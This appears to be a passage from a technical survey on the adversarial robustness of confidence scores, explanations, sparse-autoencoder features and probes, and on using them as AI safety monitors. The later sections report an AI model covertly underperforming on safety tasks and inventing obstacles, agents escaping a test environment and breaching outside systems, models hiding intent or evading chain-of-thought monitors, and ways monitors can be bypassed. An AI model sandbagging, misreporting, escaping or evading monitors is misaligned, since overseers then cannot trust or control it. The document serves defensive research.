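Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, reach the opposite conclusion. They tested 23 networks from RobustBench, a public collection of networks whose labels resist attack. For each image they searched for the highest and lowest entropy of the class probabilities that an attacker could produce. They call the difference the uncertainty span:

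span(x) = highest entropy within the budget − lowest entropy within the budget

The searches took 150 steps, with ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Leaving aside one network whose result they consider unreliable, the average span on CIFAR-10 ranged from 0.335 to 0.920, out of a maximum entropy of 2.30 for ten classes (using natural logarithms). On ImageNet it ranged from 1.35 to 2.27, out of a maximum of 6.91.

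Attackers therefore could not set the entropy to any value they liked. But the experiments did not include an ordinarily trained network, so they do not show how much of this resistance came from adversarial training. For that comparison, Ledda and colleagues refer to their earlier work, in which small changes to unfamiliar images made undefended networks more certain about them than about any familiar image.

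Their theoretical argument concerns two classes, unlimited data and training that has reached an equilibrium. If the true probability of a class is z, ordinary training converges to z. Adversarial training converges to

α = z − β(2z − 1)

where β is the largest amount by which an attacker can move the predicted probability. With z = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the network predicts 0.82. It is underconfident, and Ledda and colleagues argue that an attacker then has further to go to reach a given high confidence.

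This holds for a fixed confidence threshold, but the score is just as easy to move. An attacker can move the prediction between 0.72 and 0.92, a range of 0.2. With the same β, an attacker could move the ordinary prediction of 0.9 between 0.8 and 1, which is also a range of 0.2. The entropy span still falls from 0.50 to 0.31, because entropy changes more slowly near a probability of one half. Underconfidence alone can therefore produce a smaller span. The theory takes β as given, so it does not prove that adversarial training makes β smaller.

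The network with the smallest reliable span on CIFAR-10 had confidence that was already about 39 percentage points too low on average before any attack. A classifier that gave every class the same probability for every image would have a span of zero, but its confidence score would be useless.

Accuracy under label attacks was also a poor guide to the span. Two CIFAR-10 networks kept 63.9% and 63.4% accuracy under these attacks, but their average spans were 0.92 and 0.47. Across the 14 reliable CIFAR-10 results, higher accuracy under attack was only moderately associated with a smaller span (rank correlation of about 0.44).

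Ledda and colleagues also used entropy as an anomaly score for six of the CIFAR-10 networks. They mixed familiar images with pictures from ten new classes, then altered the new pictures to lower their entropy. For five networks, the AUROC fell from 0.82–0.84 to 0.64–0.68 (guessing gives 0.5). For the sixth, which had the largest span, it fell from 0.84 to 0.35, so the altered pictures usually had lower entropy than the familiar ones. That network still separated altered handwritten digits from familiar images with an AUROC of 0.91, so an anomaly score may resist attack on very different images but fail on similar ones.

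Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the papers measure different things. Galil and El-Yaniv test whether wrong predictions can be made to rank as more confident than right ones while every label stays fixed. Ledda and colleagues measure how far entropy can move, and their attack to raise it may change the label. Even a small change in entropy can alter the ranking if the scores are close together. If right predictions have an entropy of 0.50 and wrong ones 0.60, raising the first and lowering the second by about 0.1 reverses their order.

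Both sets of results are consistent with adversarial training reducing changes in confidence but not preventing them. The dispute is over whether the remaining changes are small enough to count as protection. A direct test would apply the same attack, with labels fixed, to RobustBench networks and ordinary networks of the same design, and compare their risk–coverage curves at each attack budget.

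### Smoothing the explanation

Dombrowski and colleagues compute the explanation map from a copy of the trained network that replaces ReLU with softplus, using β of about 1. The original network is unchanged and still makes the prediction. By their curvature theorem, a small β limits how much a small input change can alter the map.

The method is closely related to SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over N noisy copies of the input:

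φ(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ ∇S(x − ηᵢ)

A single unit shows the connection. The gradient of ReLU(w·x) is w when w·x is positive and zero otherwise. If random noise moves w·x before the unit applies ReLU, the average gradient is w multiplied by the probability that the noisy value is positive. For noise with a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve close to a Gaussian, that probability is

1 / (1 + e^(−β w·x))

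which is exactly the slope of softplus. A smaller β corresponds to more noise, with a standard deviation of about 1.8/β. Dombrowski and colleagues prove the equivalence for one layer only. In deeper networks they observed that the two methods give similar-looking maps. SmoothGrad usually needs 10 to 50 runs of the network, whereas the softplus copy needs one.

Lowering β recovered the original explanation from manipulated images for all six methods attacked. Someone who knew about the defence would attack the smoothed map directly. Under that attack, maps from both kinds of smoothing were substantially more robust than unsmoothed maps.

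The cost is that the map now describes a different function. For S(x) = max(x₁, x₂), the smoothed copy computes x₂ + softplus(x₁ − x₂), which gives these maps:

| Function | Map at (1.01, 1.00) | Map at (1.00, 1.01) | Map at (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Softplus, β = 10 | (0.525, 0.475) | (0.475, 0.525) | (0.99995, 0.00005) |
| Softplus, β = 1 | (0.502, 0.498) | (0.498, 0.502) | (0.73, 0.27) |

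With β = 1, the map hardly changes between the first two inputs. But at (2, 1) it gives x₂ 27% of the importance, although x₂ would have to rise by more than 1 to affect the real output. With β = 10, the map is still stable near the kink and almost exactly right at (2, 1). Smoothing is therefore useful when it acts over distances larger than the attacker's budget but smaller than the differences that matter to the user. These distances are harder to determine in a deep network.

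Near the kink, the smoothed map may be more useful because it gives x₂ some of the importance that the exact gradient does not capture.

### Training for low curvature

The mismatch disappears if the softplus network also makes the predictions. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* trains such networks and adds two further remedies. One is weight decay, which penalises large weights. The other penalises the Hessian H of the winning score directly:

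total loss = ordinary loss + ζ Σ ‖H(x)‖_F², summed over the training images

Here ζ sets the strength of the penalty and ‖H‖_F is the Frobenius norm. The training procedure estimates ‖H‖_F² without computing the whole Hessian, which would take one backward pass for every input number. It draws a random vector v with independent standard Gaussian entries and differentiates v·∇S to obtain Hv. The expected value of ‖Hv‖² equals ‖H‖_F². Each draw takes about one extra backward pass, and averaging several draws gives a better estimate.

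The argument for weight decay relies on an upper bound that multiplies the norms of the layers' weights. If every weight in a ten-layer network shrinks by 10%, the bound falls by at least 69%. But in a ReLU network without constant terms, the same change multiplies every output and slope by 0.35 and leaves the normalised map unchanged. Part of the improvement in the bound can therefore be due to scale alone. Weight decay helps the normalised map only if training also finds a differently shaped function.

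In the paper's main experiments, small CIFAR-10 networks with all three remedies had the most stable maps under Gaussian noise that left the output nearly unchanged. This is good evidence about ordinary disturbances, but a deliberate attack can do far more damage.

### Averaging any bounded property over noise

Randomised smoothing turns the idea of averaging over noise into a guarantee. It applies to any property φ whose values lie between 0 and 1, such as a confidence score, a probe's probability or one entry of a normalised attribution map. For an internal feature, φ can be 1 when the feature is active and 0 when it is not. The smoothed property is the average

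φ̂(x) = E[φ(x + η)]

where every entry of η is independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The original φ can jump, but φ̂ cannot, because the noisy copies of two nearby inputs cover almost the same region. Its Lipschitz constant in the Euclidean norm is at most

1 / (σ√(2π)) ≈ 0.4/σ

A sharper version uses the starting value. Let G(z) be the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z, and let G⁻¹ be its inverse. Then

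φ̂(x + δ) ≥ G( G⁻¹(φ̂(x)) − ‖δ‖₂/σ )

and replacing the minus sign with a plus gives the upper limit.

Suppose σ = 0.25, the smoothed value is 0.90, and the input change has Euclidean length 0.1. The calculation is

G⁻¹(0.90) = 1.28
1.28 − 0.1/0.25 = 0.88
G(0.88) = 0.81

The smoothed value therefore stays at or above 0.81. The upper limit is 0.95, and the simpler Lipschitz bound guarantees only 0.74.

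The worst case is a property that equals 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other. To have an average of 0.90, the input must be 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.32, from the boundary, on the side where the property is 1. A change of 0.1 straight towards the boundary reduces that distance to 0.22, and 81% of the noisy copies still fall on that side. For any other property with a starting average of 0.90, a change of this size leaves the average at 0.81 or higher.

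In practice, a computer estimates the average from a finite number of noisy copies. If 10,000 copies average 0.90, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true average above 0.881 with 99.9% confidence. The guaranteed value after the attack is then 0.78.

Image size is a more serious problem. In a 224×224 colour image, changing every input number by one brightness step produces a change of length 1.52. With σ = 0.25, the guarantee for such a change is practically zero. A guarantee of 0.81 would require σ = 3.8 on pixels that range from 0 to 1, and that much noise would hide the image.

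The guarantee also applies to φ̂, which may be a poor measurement even when φ is a good one. For example, a probe that is accurate on clean images may be unreliable on noisy copies. For text, Gaussian noise can only be added to the vectors inside the model, so the guarantee covers small changes to those vectors. Replacing one token with another may change them much more.

### Interval bounds on gradients

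The entries of a raw gradient have no fixed range, so the bound above does not apply to them without rescaling. Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, use intervals to bound each entry. They start with the box of all inputs within ε of x and compute a range for every unit in the forward pass. Those ranges limit the slope of each activation function. A backward pass then combines the slope limits into lower and upper bounds on each entry of the input gradient.

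The limits form a box that contains every gradient an attacker can reach. To rule out any attack that changes the explanation by more than a threshold, the verifier finds the corner of the box furthest from the original gradient. If that corner is within the threshold, no such attack exists. To rule out an attack with a chosen target, the verifier finds the point of the box nearest the target and checks that it is too far away for the attack to succeed.

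The function max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is an example. At (1.01, 1.00) with ε = 0.001, the difference x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.008 and 0.012. It is always positive, so the gradient stays at (1, 0) and the explanation is certified. With ε = 0.01, the difference lies between −0.01 and 0.03, so the slope of ReLU can be anything from 0 to 1, and so can each entry of the gradient.

This second box contains (1, 1), although the real gradient is (1, 0) on one side of the kink and (0, 1) on the other. The verifier therefore cannot rule out an attack with target (1, 1), even though no such attack can succeed. Verification researchers call such a method sound because it never certifies a vulnerable explanation, and incomplete because it may fail to certify a safe one. For the softplus copy with β = 1, the same calculation bounds the entry for x₁ between 0.4975 and 0.5075.

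The procedure takes about as much computation as four forward passes. But in a deep network, the intervals usually widen at every layer because the procedure doesn't account for how units vary together. Wicker and colleagues therefore include the width of the final box in the training objective. They report that, of the training methods they tested, only theirs produced certified explanations on all six datasets, which range from financial tables to medical images.

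Stronger robust training makes the network more linear. On a two-dimensional toy dataset of two interlocking crescents, the most extreme setting produced a globally linear classifier. Its gradient is the same everywhere, so its explanation is perfectly stable, but a straight boundary can't separate the crescents.

The same method can bound the effect of altered weights by letting each weight W vary by γ|W| and computing every gradient that could result. This covers small tampering, but a supplier who retrained the model to give misleading explanations could move its weights well outside that range.

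### Certified calibration and anomaly detection

Limits on each confidence score also give a limit on calibration error. Suppose that the attacker can move the confidence of prediction i only between lowᵢ and highᵢ without changing its label. The worst possible error satisfies

ECE ≤ (1/N) [ Σ over right predictions (1 − lowᵢ) + Σ over wrong predictions highᵢ ]

Take a classifier that is right 90% of the time and always has a smoothed confidence of 0.90. Its calibration error is zero. With the limits from the earlier example, an attacker might lower every right prediction to 0.81 and raise every wrong one to 0.95. The calibration error could then reach

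0.9 × 0.19 + 0.1 × 0.95 ≈ 0.27

No individual confidence score moved by more than 0.09. Calibration error can therefore be large even when each score has a tight certificate, because the attacker can shift confidence in correct and incorrect predictions in opposite directions.

One prediction is certified to rank above another only if their certified confidence ranges don't overlap. A right prediction that starts at 0.90 is certain to stay above a wrong one only if the wrong one starts below about 0.68. An attacker could raise a wrong prediction that starts higher to 0.81 or more, which is within the right prediction's range.

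For anomaly detection, the important limit is the highest confidence that an unfamiliar input can reach. The upper limits that Bitterwolf and colleagues computed are certificates of this kind. Given a range for each class score, the confidence in class k satisfies

pₖ ≤ 1 / (1 + Σ exp(lowⱼ − highₖ)), summed over the other classes j

If a verifier shows that all ten scores for a noise image stay between −0.2 and 0.2 under any change within the budget, no class can receive a probability above about 0.14. A system that accepts only inputs with confidence above 0.5 will then reject every such altered version. An attacker could still make a familiar image look anomalous, and preventing that would require a lower limit on confidence around familiar images. The guarantee also doesn't cover unfamiliar images that nobody has checked.

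### Verifying a sparse autoencoder

Ladner and Althoff applied formal verification to the networks that translate a language model's activations into features. For a sparse autoencoder, they wanted the smallest δ for which

largest entry of |h − ĥ| ≤ δ for every h in the set

where h is the hidden representation, ĥ is the autoencoder's reconstruction, and the set is a box around the activations that rewordings of a sentence produced. An attack finds a point with a large error, which gives a lower limit on δ. The verifier computes an upper limit. The true value lies between them.

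In GPT-2, both limits rose in later layers. Imprecise verification could have raised only the upper limit, so the autoencoders do reconstruct those layers less accurately. At layer 1, the verifier proved that δ was below 1, but the model's activations also moved by about that much when the input changed, so even this error was not negligible.

Retraining the layer 6 autoencoder with the verifier's error limits in the training objective lowered the upper limit on δ by about 90%. The paper also reports this as a relative error volume of about 10⁻⁷⁷⁹, which is the ratio of the new limit to the old one (about 0.1) raised to the 768th power, because the layer has 768 activations.

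The features improved much less. Of the 20 highest-scoring features on the original sentence, the verifier could prove that only two or three would remain in the top 20 throughout the box. A feature passes this test if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest possible score. With a top two instead of a top 20, suppose three features have these ranges:

- A: 4 to 6
- B: 2 to 5
- C: 1 to 3

A is safe, because only B can reach 4. B is not, because both A and C can reach 2.

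The test is conservative because it compares one feature's lowest score with the highest scores of all the others, and these may never occur at the same point in the box. The other 17 or 18 features may therefore stay in the top 20 even though the test could not prove it. Retraining also reduced the average number of active features to 13.9, so the top 20 would often include inactive features.

Ladner and Althoff attribute the weak result to GPT-2, which often changes its own next-token prediction after a small rewording. Another explanation is that the retraining objective concerns reconstruction. If two features add nearly the same vector to ĥ, replacing one with the other barely changes the reconstruction but changes the label a person reads. A small δ therefore does not guarantee stable features. Stable features do not guarantee a small δ either, because, as Ladner and Althoff point out,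 an autoencoder that always activated the same harmless features would pass the overlap test perfectly, whatever the model was doing.

If the language model is partly responsible, training it adversarially might help. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, continued training GPT-2 Small on a billion tokens, once normally and once with attacks on the token vectors. The attack raised the ordinary model's loss by 1.64 and the robust model's by 0.36. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the robust model's activations with 2.65% less error. On sentences where the model must supply the right person's name, 1,196 features were active at the relevant words in the robust model, compared with 1,612 in the ordinary one.

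Fewer features may be easier to inspect, but Elimadi's comparison does not measure whether the same features stay active when the input changes. Both models almost always chose the right name, but the training lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.44 on a task that requires a year later than a given one.

### Adaptive attacks and the limits of a proof

A defence without a proof needs testing by someone who knows how it works. Ledda and colleagues marked their result for one RobustBench network as unreliable because they used only gradient-based attacks, and that network's design hides useful gradients from an attacker. Its average uncertainty span was only 0.149, less than half that of any other network. Even RobustBench's standard collection of attacks made its labels seem more robust than they were. A better attack built adversarial examples on another network and transferred them to this one.

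Elimadi checked for a similar problem by comparing a one-step attack with a ten-step attack. If the ten-step attack does much more damage, resistance to the one-step attack is little evidence of robustness. Two of the six adversarially trained models failed this check. But both attacks use the model's gradients, so a model would pass if both failed equally because its gradients were uninformative.

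The right adaptive attack depends on the defence. Against SmoothGrad, the attacker should differentiate the average map over noisy copies of the input, not the map for a single copy. Against an autoencoder that keeps only the highest scores, the attacker should target the scores before the cutoff, because they still have a gradient.

A certificate removes the need to guess the best attack, but only for the inputs it covers. A certificate for bounded pixel changes does not cover a rotated or cropped photograph. The language-model certificates are narrower still, because Ladner and Althoff verified each layer separately, using activations from the rewordings they had collected. A different rewording could produce activations outside the box.

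Certifying the whole model would require proving that every set of activations leaving one block fits inside the set verified for the next. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the verified set is about five times too small. Even a complete chain of proofs would cover only the features that the autoencoder has. If none of these features represents a dangerous concept, a person reading them will not see that concept, however faithfully the autoencoder reconstructs the activations.

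## Using a derived property as a safety signal

Few of the derived properties that people monitor come with a certificate. Operators who use a probe, a confidence score or an anomaly score to block a network's answers usually rely on the signal's accuracy in tests. That accuracy may not last once someone has a reason to change the signal or training rewards changing it.

### From steepness to a wrong decision

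The argument from fragility to safety signals has three steps:

1. A steep network computes the signal.
2. A steep function can take very different values at inputs that lie close together.
3. Accuracy on ordinary inputs therefore does not limit the error on inputs that someone chooses.

Step 1 has to be checked for each signal because some properties, such as mean brightness, barely change under a small pixel budget. Step 2 is true wherever the slope is large enough, but a steep slope at some inputs doesn't make every input vulnerable.

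Step 3 follows from the difference between average-case and worst-case error. A test on ordinary inputs estimates only the average error. This can be almost 0 even if every input has a harmful neighbour, because these neighbours may be so rare that the test never includes one.

A system with excellent average performance can still fail almost completely against an opponent trained to exploit it. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes an extreme case in the board game Go. Researchers trained a program to exploit KataGo, which plays at a superhuman level. Their program won 97% of its games against KataGo, although its training took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The program could make any legal move, so this is not a result about small input changes.

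The argument also requires the right decision to be the same before and after the change, a condition the three steps leave out. This is a safe assumption when every pixel changes by 1/255, but less safe for text, where a single edit can reverse the meaning.

### A margin of one brightness step

Suppose that a monitor blocks an image when a signal φ exceeds a threshold θ. For one dangerous image, φ is 2.0 above θ, and the gradient of φ has a 1-norm of 500, with pixel values between 0 and 1. By the first-order formula, a change of ε per pixel can lower φ by about 500ε. The attacker therefore needs

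ε = 2.0 / 500 = 0.004

Changing every pixel's brightness by one step (1/255, or about 0.0039) lowers φ by 1.96, leaving it only 0.04 above the threshold.

Testing with random noise would not reveal this. With the image size and Gaussian slopes assumed earlier, random signs at ε = 0.004 typically change φ by only about 0.0065, so a tester could try millions of noisy copies without seeing a failure.

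If the slopes stay roughly constant over a larger change, φ would have to start 15.7 above the threshold to stay above it under a perturbation budget of 8/255.

### A person who chooses the inputs

Most of the image experiments are relevant here because they show that someone with a network's weights can change its explanations, reorder its confidence scores and make unfamiliar images look ordinary. The evidence is weaker for a user who can only type text into a language model and read the reply. Li and colleagues changed many features by editing one token, but they used the model's weights to choose the edit. Monitors that read a language model's internal activations can also fail when someone optimises the input against them.

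A user can get past a monitor through repeated attempts, even without optimising the input. If the monitor misses one dangerous request in a thousand, and each attempt is independent, a user who makes 693 attempts has an even chance of getting at least one through. If the operator suspends the account after the first blocked request, that chance falls to one in a thousand. The harm therefore depends on how the operator responds to an alarm as well as on the monitor's accuracy.

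### A training process that rewards a good reading

A training process can defeat a signal without anyone intending it to. Suppose that a developer trains a model to maximise

task reward − c · φ

where φ is a reading that rises when the model seems to be deceiving its user, and c sets the size of the penalty. Training can lower φ by making the model less deceptive. It can also lower φ by changing how the model represents or expresses deception, so that φ no longer detects it. The formula rewards both changes equally.

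The experiments with altered inputs are only indirect evidence for this. They show that a reading can stop matching what it is supposed to measure, but they changed pixels within a set budget, while training changes the weights and has no such limit. The experiment that manipulated a network's weights to produce misleading saliency maps is closer evidence, although that network was deliberately trained to mislead.

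More direct evidence comes from the chain of thought, the reasoning that many language models write out before they answer. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that another language model could detect cheating on tasks by reading this reasoning. When researchers penalised the monitored model for expressing bad intentions in its chain of thought, most of the misbehaviour continued, but the model hid its intent. OpenAI recommended against applying strong training pressure directly to the chain of thought.

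The FAR.AI essay separates a system's ability to exploit the model that checks it from its incentive to do so. When the checking model supplies the training reward, the essay rates both the incentive and the overall risk as high. For tools that developers use only to audit the finished system, it rates the ability as low, the incentive as medium and the risk as low to medium. These ratings are the writers' judgements rather than measurements.

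Keeping a signal out of the reward does not remove all the pressure on it. The essay points out that some pressure returns if developers use an auditing tool to decide whether to stop a training run or change its settings. Suppose an audit wrongly passes 5% of unsafe models. If a developer trains 20 unsafe versions and the audit's errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. If the developer releases the first version to pass, the audit has helped select an unsafe model that it fails to detect.

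### Ordinary variation

Signals also fail when nobody is trying to defeat them. The evidence for this comes from tests with random noise, paraphrases and new kinds of data. When real paraphrases switch off a feature, or a probe trained on competition problems does poorly on school problems, the failure rate is a fair estimate of what an operator will see on similar inputs. Worst-case searches are much less useful for estimating that rate.

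A monitor can also miss behaviour it was not built to recognise. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, quotes OpenAI researchers who noticed that GPT-6 Astra, the company's leading model in September 2026, was abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that did not exist. In most of these sessions the chain of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment. The researchers then gave Astra matched coding tasks. It completed about 10% of the hidden requirements when they described the task as safety research, and about 16% when they described it as capabilities work.

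Marcus Williams, one of the researchers, said they had no evidence of a strategy. He thought a simpler explanation was that the model treats such tasks as suspicious but avoids refusing them openly. If so, the monitors missed a consistent drop in performance even though nothing was optimising against them. Making the signal less steep would not close this gap in the monitors' coverage.

### Can a detector protect a fragile signal?

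An operator might add a detector that rejects altered inputs before they reach the signal. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector robust to changes of a given size can be converted into a classifier robust to changes half that size, if computing time is unlimited. By this measure, rejecting altered inputs is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly, although many researchers had assumed for years that it was easier.

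In this proof a detector is a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust on an example x at budget ε if it meets two conditions:

- It gives the correct label to x itself.
- It either rejects or correctly labels every input within ε of x.

Rejecting the unaltered x counts as an error. Without this rule, a detector that rejected everything would be perfectly robust.

Given such a detector, Tramèr builds an ordinary classifier, which must always give a label. It handles an input x̂, which an attacker may have altered, as follows:

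1. Run the detector on x̂. If it gives a label, output that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search for an input x′ within ε/2 of x̂ that the detector accepts, and output the detector's label for x′.
3. If there is no such input, output a random label.

Suppose that the attacker has moved x by at most ε/2. The search in step 2 must succeed, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. Whichever x′ the search finds, the triangle inequality gives

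d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

where d is the distance between two inputs. The detector is robust on x at budget ε, so any label it gives to x′ is correct. A detector that is robust on 75% of examples at ε therefore yields a classifier that is robust on at least 75% at ε/2.

Tramèr notes that the same factor of two appears in error-correcting codes. If a sender transmits 0 as 000 and 1 as 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped digits but can correct only one.

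Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects an input x̂ if any input within ε/2 of it receives a different label. To get a wrong label accepted, an attacker who starts from x must find an x̂ within ε whose whole neighbourhood has that label. This is impossible because the point halfway between x and x̂ lies in that neighbourhood and is also within ε/2 of x, where the classifier is always right. The paper states this result for any measure of distance, but the proof needs a halfway point, which may not exist for text. For example, no sentence lies halfway between two that differ by a single token.

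### What the proof assumes

The distance must obey the triangle inequality. Tramèr points out that this requirement excludes the usual measure for adversarial patches, the number of adjacent pixels an attacker can replace.

A more important limitation is the search in step 2, which is intractable for a deep network. The proof therefore gives no practical classifier, and an efficient robust detector could still exist where no efficient robust classifier does. Tramèr argues, but does not prove, that unlimited computation probably would not make robust classification much easier. In one theoretical task, a robust classifier needs more training data no matter how much computation is available. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so limited computation does not appear to be the obstacle.

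The result is most useful for checking claims about detectors. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and compared the robustness claimed for each at ε with that of the best known classifier at ε/2. For 12 of them, the claim implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed. One CIFAR-10 detector had a claimed robust accuracy of 75% against changes of Euclidean length 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at length 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Most of the 14 studies had tested only fixed attacks, which were not designed to fool the detector, and stronger attacks later broke many of the detectors.

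Results for certified defences closely match the factor of two. One classifier had a certified accuracy of 39% at a perturbation size of 4/255, and another group's detector had 37% at twice that size, 8/255.

A signal that sorts inputs into "dangerous" and "harmless" is a classifier, so protecting it is a robust classification problem. If no classifier for the task, however slow, could withstand changes of more than one brightness step, no detector could withstand changes of more than two. An operator who tolerates false alarms can make a more believable claim, because a detector that rejects 20% of ordinary inputs has a robust accuracy of at most 80% and implies no higher accuracy for a classifier.

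### Several signals from one network

If three monitors each miss 10% of dangerous inputs, and their errors are independent, only 0.1% get past all three. This can be a reasonable estimate for accidental errors. It fails when an attacker chooses the inputs, because the attacker looks for a single change that lowers all three readings.

The first-order theory gives an idea of the extra protection. Suppose that m signals all start a distance M above their thresholds, that each gradient has 1-norm G, and that the slopes resemble Gaussian draws with correlation ρ between any two signals. If there are many more pixels than signals, the smallest change per pixel that brings all of them down to their thresholds is about

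ε = (M / G) · √( m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) )

With M = 2.0 and G = 500, as in the earlier example, ten signals give these values:

| Correlation between gradients | Change needed per pixel | In brightness steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0126 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.0054 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.0042 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0.0040 | 1.0 |

Even ten unrelated signals only triple the size of the input change an attacker needs, and ten signals with a correlation of 0.5 increase it by about a third. The most useful signal to add is one whose gradient opposes the others, because if lowering one reading necessarily raises another, no small change can defeat both.

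Signals from one network are probably related, because they share all the layers below the point where they are read. If an altered input produces the same hidden representation as a harmless one, every probe on that layer gives the same reading for both, no matter how many probes there are. Sabour and colleagues altered photographs to produce nearly the same hidden representations as other photographs, although their attack also changed the label.

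Using separate networks is better but may not be enough. In white-box tests by Galil and El-Yaniv, an ensemble of ten networks lost most of its benefit when the attack could change each pixel by about one brightness step. Tramèr cites a 2017 paper by He and colleagues titled *Adversarial Example Defenses: Ensembles of Weak Defenses Are Not Strong*.

### What makes a signal harder to defeat

Fragile signals can still be useful. Attacks are harder when the attacker can't see the weights or the signal's reading, and Galil and El-Yaniv's confidence attack did much less damage without the weights. The FAR.AI essay warns against relying on secrecy, since researchers have often attacked systems they could not inspect. But it also says a one-off final check should be hard to exploit, because the system under test may know little about the check and cannot practise against it.

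A larger margin also helps, but it causes more false alarms. Suppose that the readings for harmless inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those for dangerous inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 4 and the same standard deviation. With a threshold of 2, the monitor wrongly blocks 2.3% of harmless inputs, and the average dangerous input is 2 above the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 1 raises that margin to 3, so the attacker needs a change of 0.006 per pixel instead of 0.004, but the monitor then blocks 16% of harmless inputs. The lower threshold is worthwhile if a blocked input only goes to a quick second review, and much less so if blocking it stops a user's work.

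Some checks do not depend on the signal. If an operator reviews a random 5% of the cases that a monitor has passed, the attacker can't lower that rate by lowering the monitor's reading. If an attack takes 45 separate actions, the operator has a 90% chance of reviewing at least one of them, but if it takes a single action, the chance is 5%. The operator must still recognise the problem in the reviewed case. Network logs are also independent of the signal, because they record which computers a program contacted regardless of the model's activations.

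A signal can also be useful against errors that no attacker designed. A monitor that catches 90% of accidental failures and no deliberate attacks would prevent most of the harm in a system with a thousand accidents a year and no attackers. It would prevent very little of the harm in a system where one attack could do more damage than all the accidents together. Reporting a single accuracy figure for accidents and attacks hides this difference.

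### How OpenAI uses readings from activations

OpenAI's 2026 documents show that it relies on derived properties of this kind. In *Path to Astra* (September), OpenAI wrote that it had added activation classifiers to detect cyber abuse of an earlier model, GPT-5.6. The users these classifiers monitor choose the model's inputs.

OpenAI also uses activations to monitor its own models for misbehaviour. In July 2026 its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI had expanded a system in which activation classifiers inspect every token a model produces and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical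 security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The system adds an estimated 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models.

In a later post, published on 29 October, OpenAI gives the probes a limited role. They are the first of four layers, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, and OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible, even if they raise false alarms. A language model then reviews the agent's reasoning and actions, and an investigating agent examines whatever that reviewer flags. Activity from the most advanced reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, skips the probes and goes directly to the reviewing model. Activity from internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, does the same.

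OpenAI also sends the reviewing model a random 5% of the activity that the probes do not flag. According to Diario TI's report on the same post, it does this because it is still assessing whether the probes detect unknown kinds of misalignment. For sensitive work, a fourth layer compares the agent's transcript with network logs to determine whether to alert a person.

To test the expanded system, OpenAI replayed the agents' recorded behaviour from July. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents' first escape, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is useful evidence that the system would catch a repeat of the same incident. But OpenAI ran the test itself, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation. The recorded agents also could not adapt to the new monitors, which makes the replay similar to the fixed attacks in the detector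 studies that Tramèr criticised.

The evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research each sent one person to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August to examine an earlier version of its monitoring system. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes. Even a perfectly robust probe would miss actions hidden in this way, because it can only assess the activity that reaches it.

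### Chains of thought and safety cases

OpenAI's reviewing model also reads the chain of thought, which is text written by the monitored model. The margin calculation does not apply to this text because it requires a number with a slope for each pixel. The reviewing model is also a neural network, and its suspicion score may be fragile. The more immediate concern is that the monitored model can change what it writes.

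In *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra*, from September, OpenAI concluded that models of Astra's class could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions. It based this conclusion largely on tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI also describes Astra as less likely overall than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

Other tests measured how well the models could alter their reasoning on request. With reasoning chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed these requests in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. Some successful simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings contained only actions and no chain of thought. A newer model's system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that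 GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this monitoring in some tests.

OpenAI is investigating activation monitoring as one alternative to relying only on visible reasoning. This could help if a model has less control over its activations than over its words. But it would also mean relying more on activation readings, which, unlike text, have gradients an optimiser can follow.

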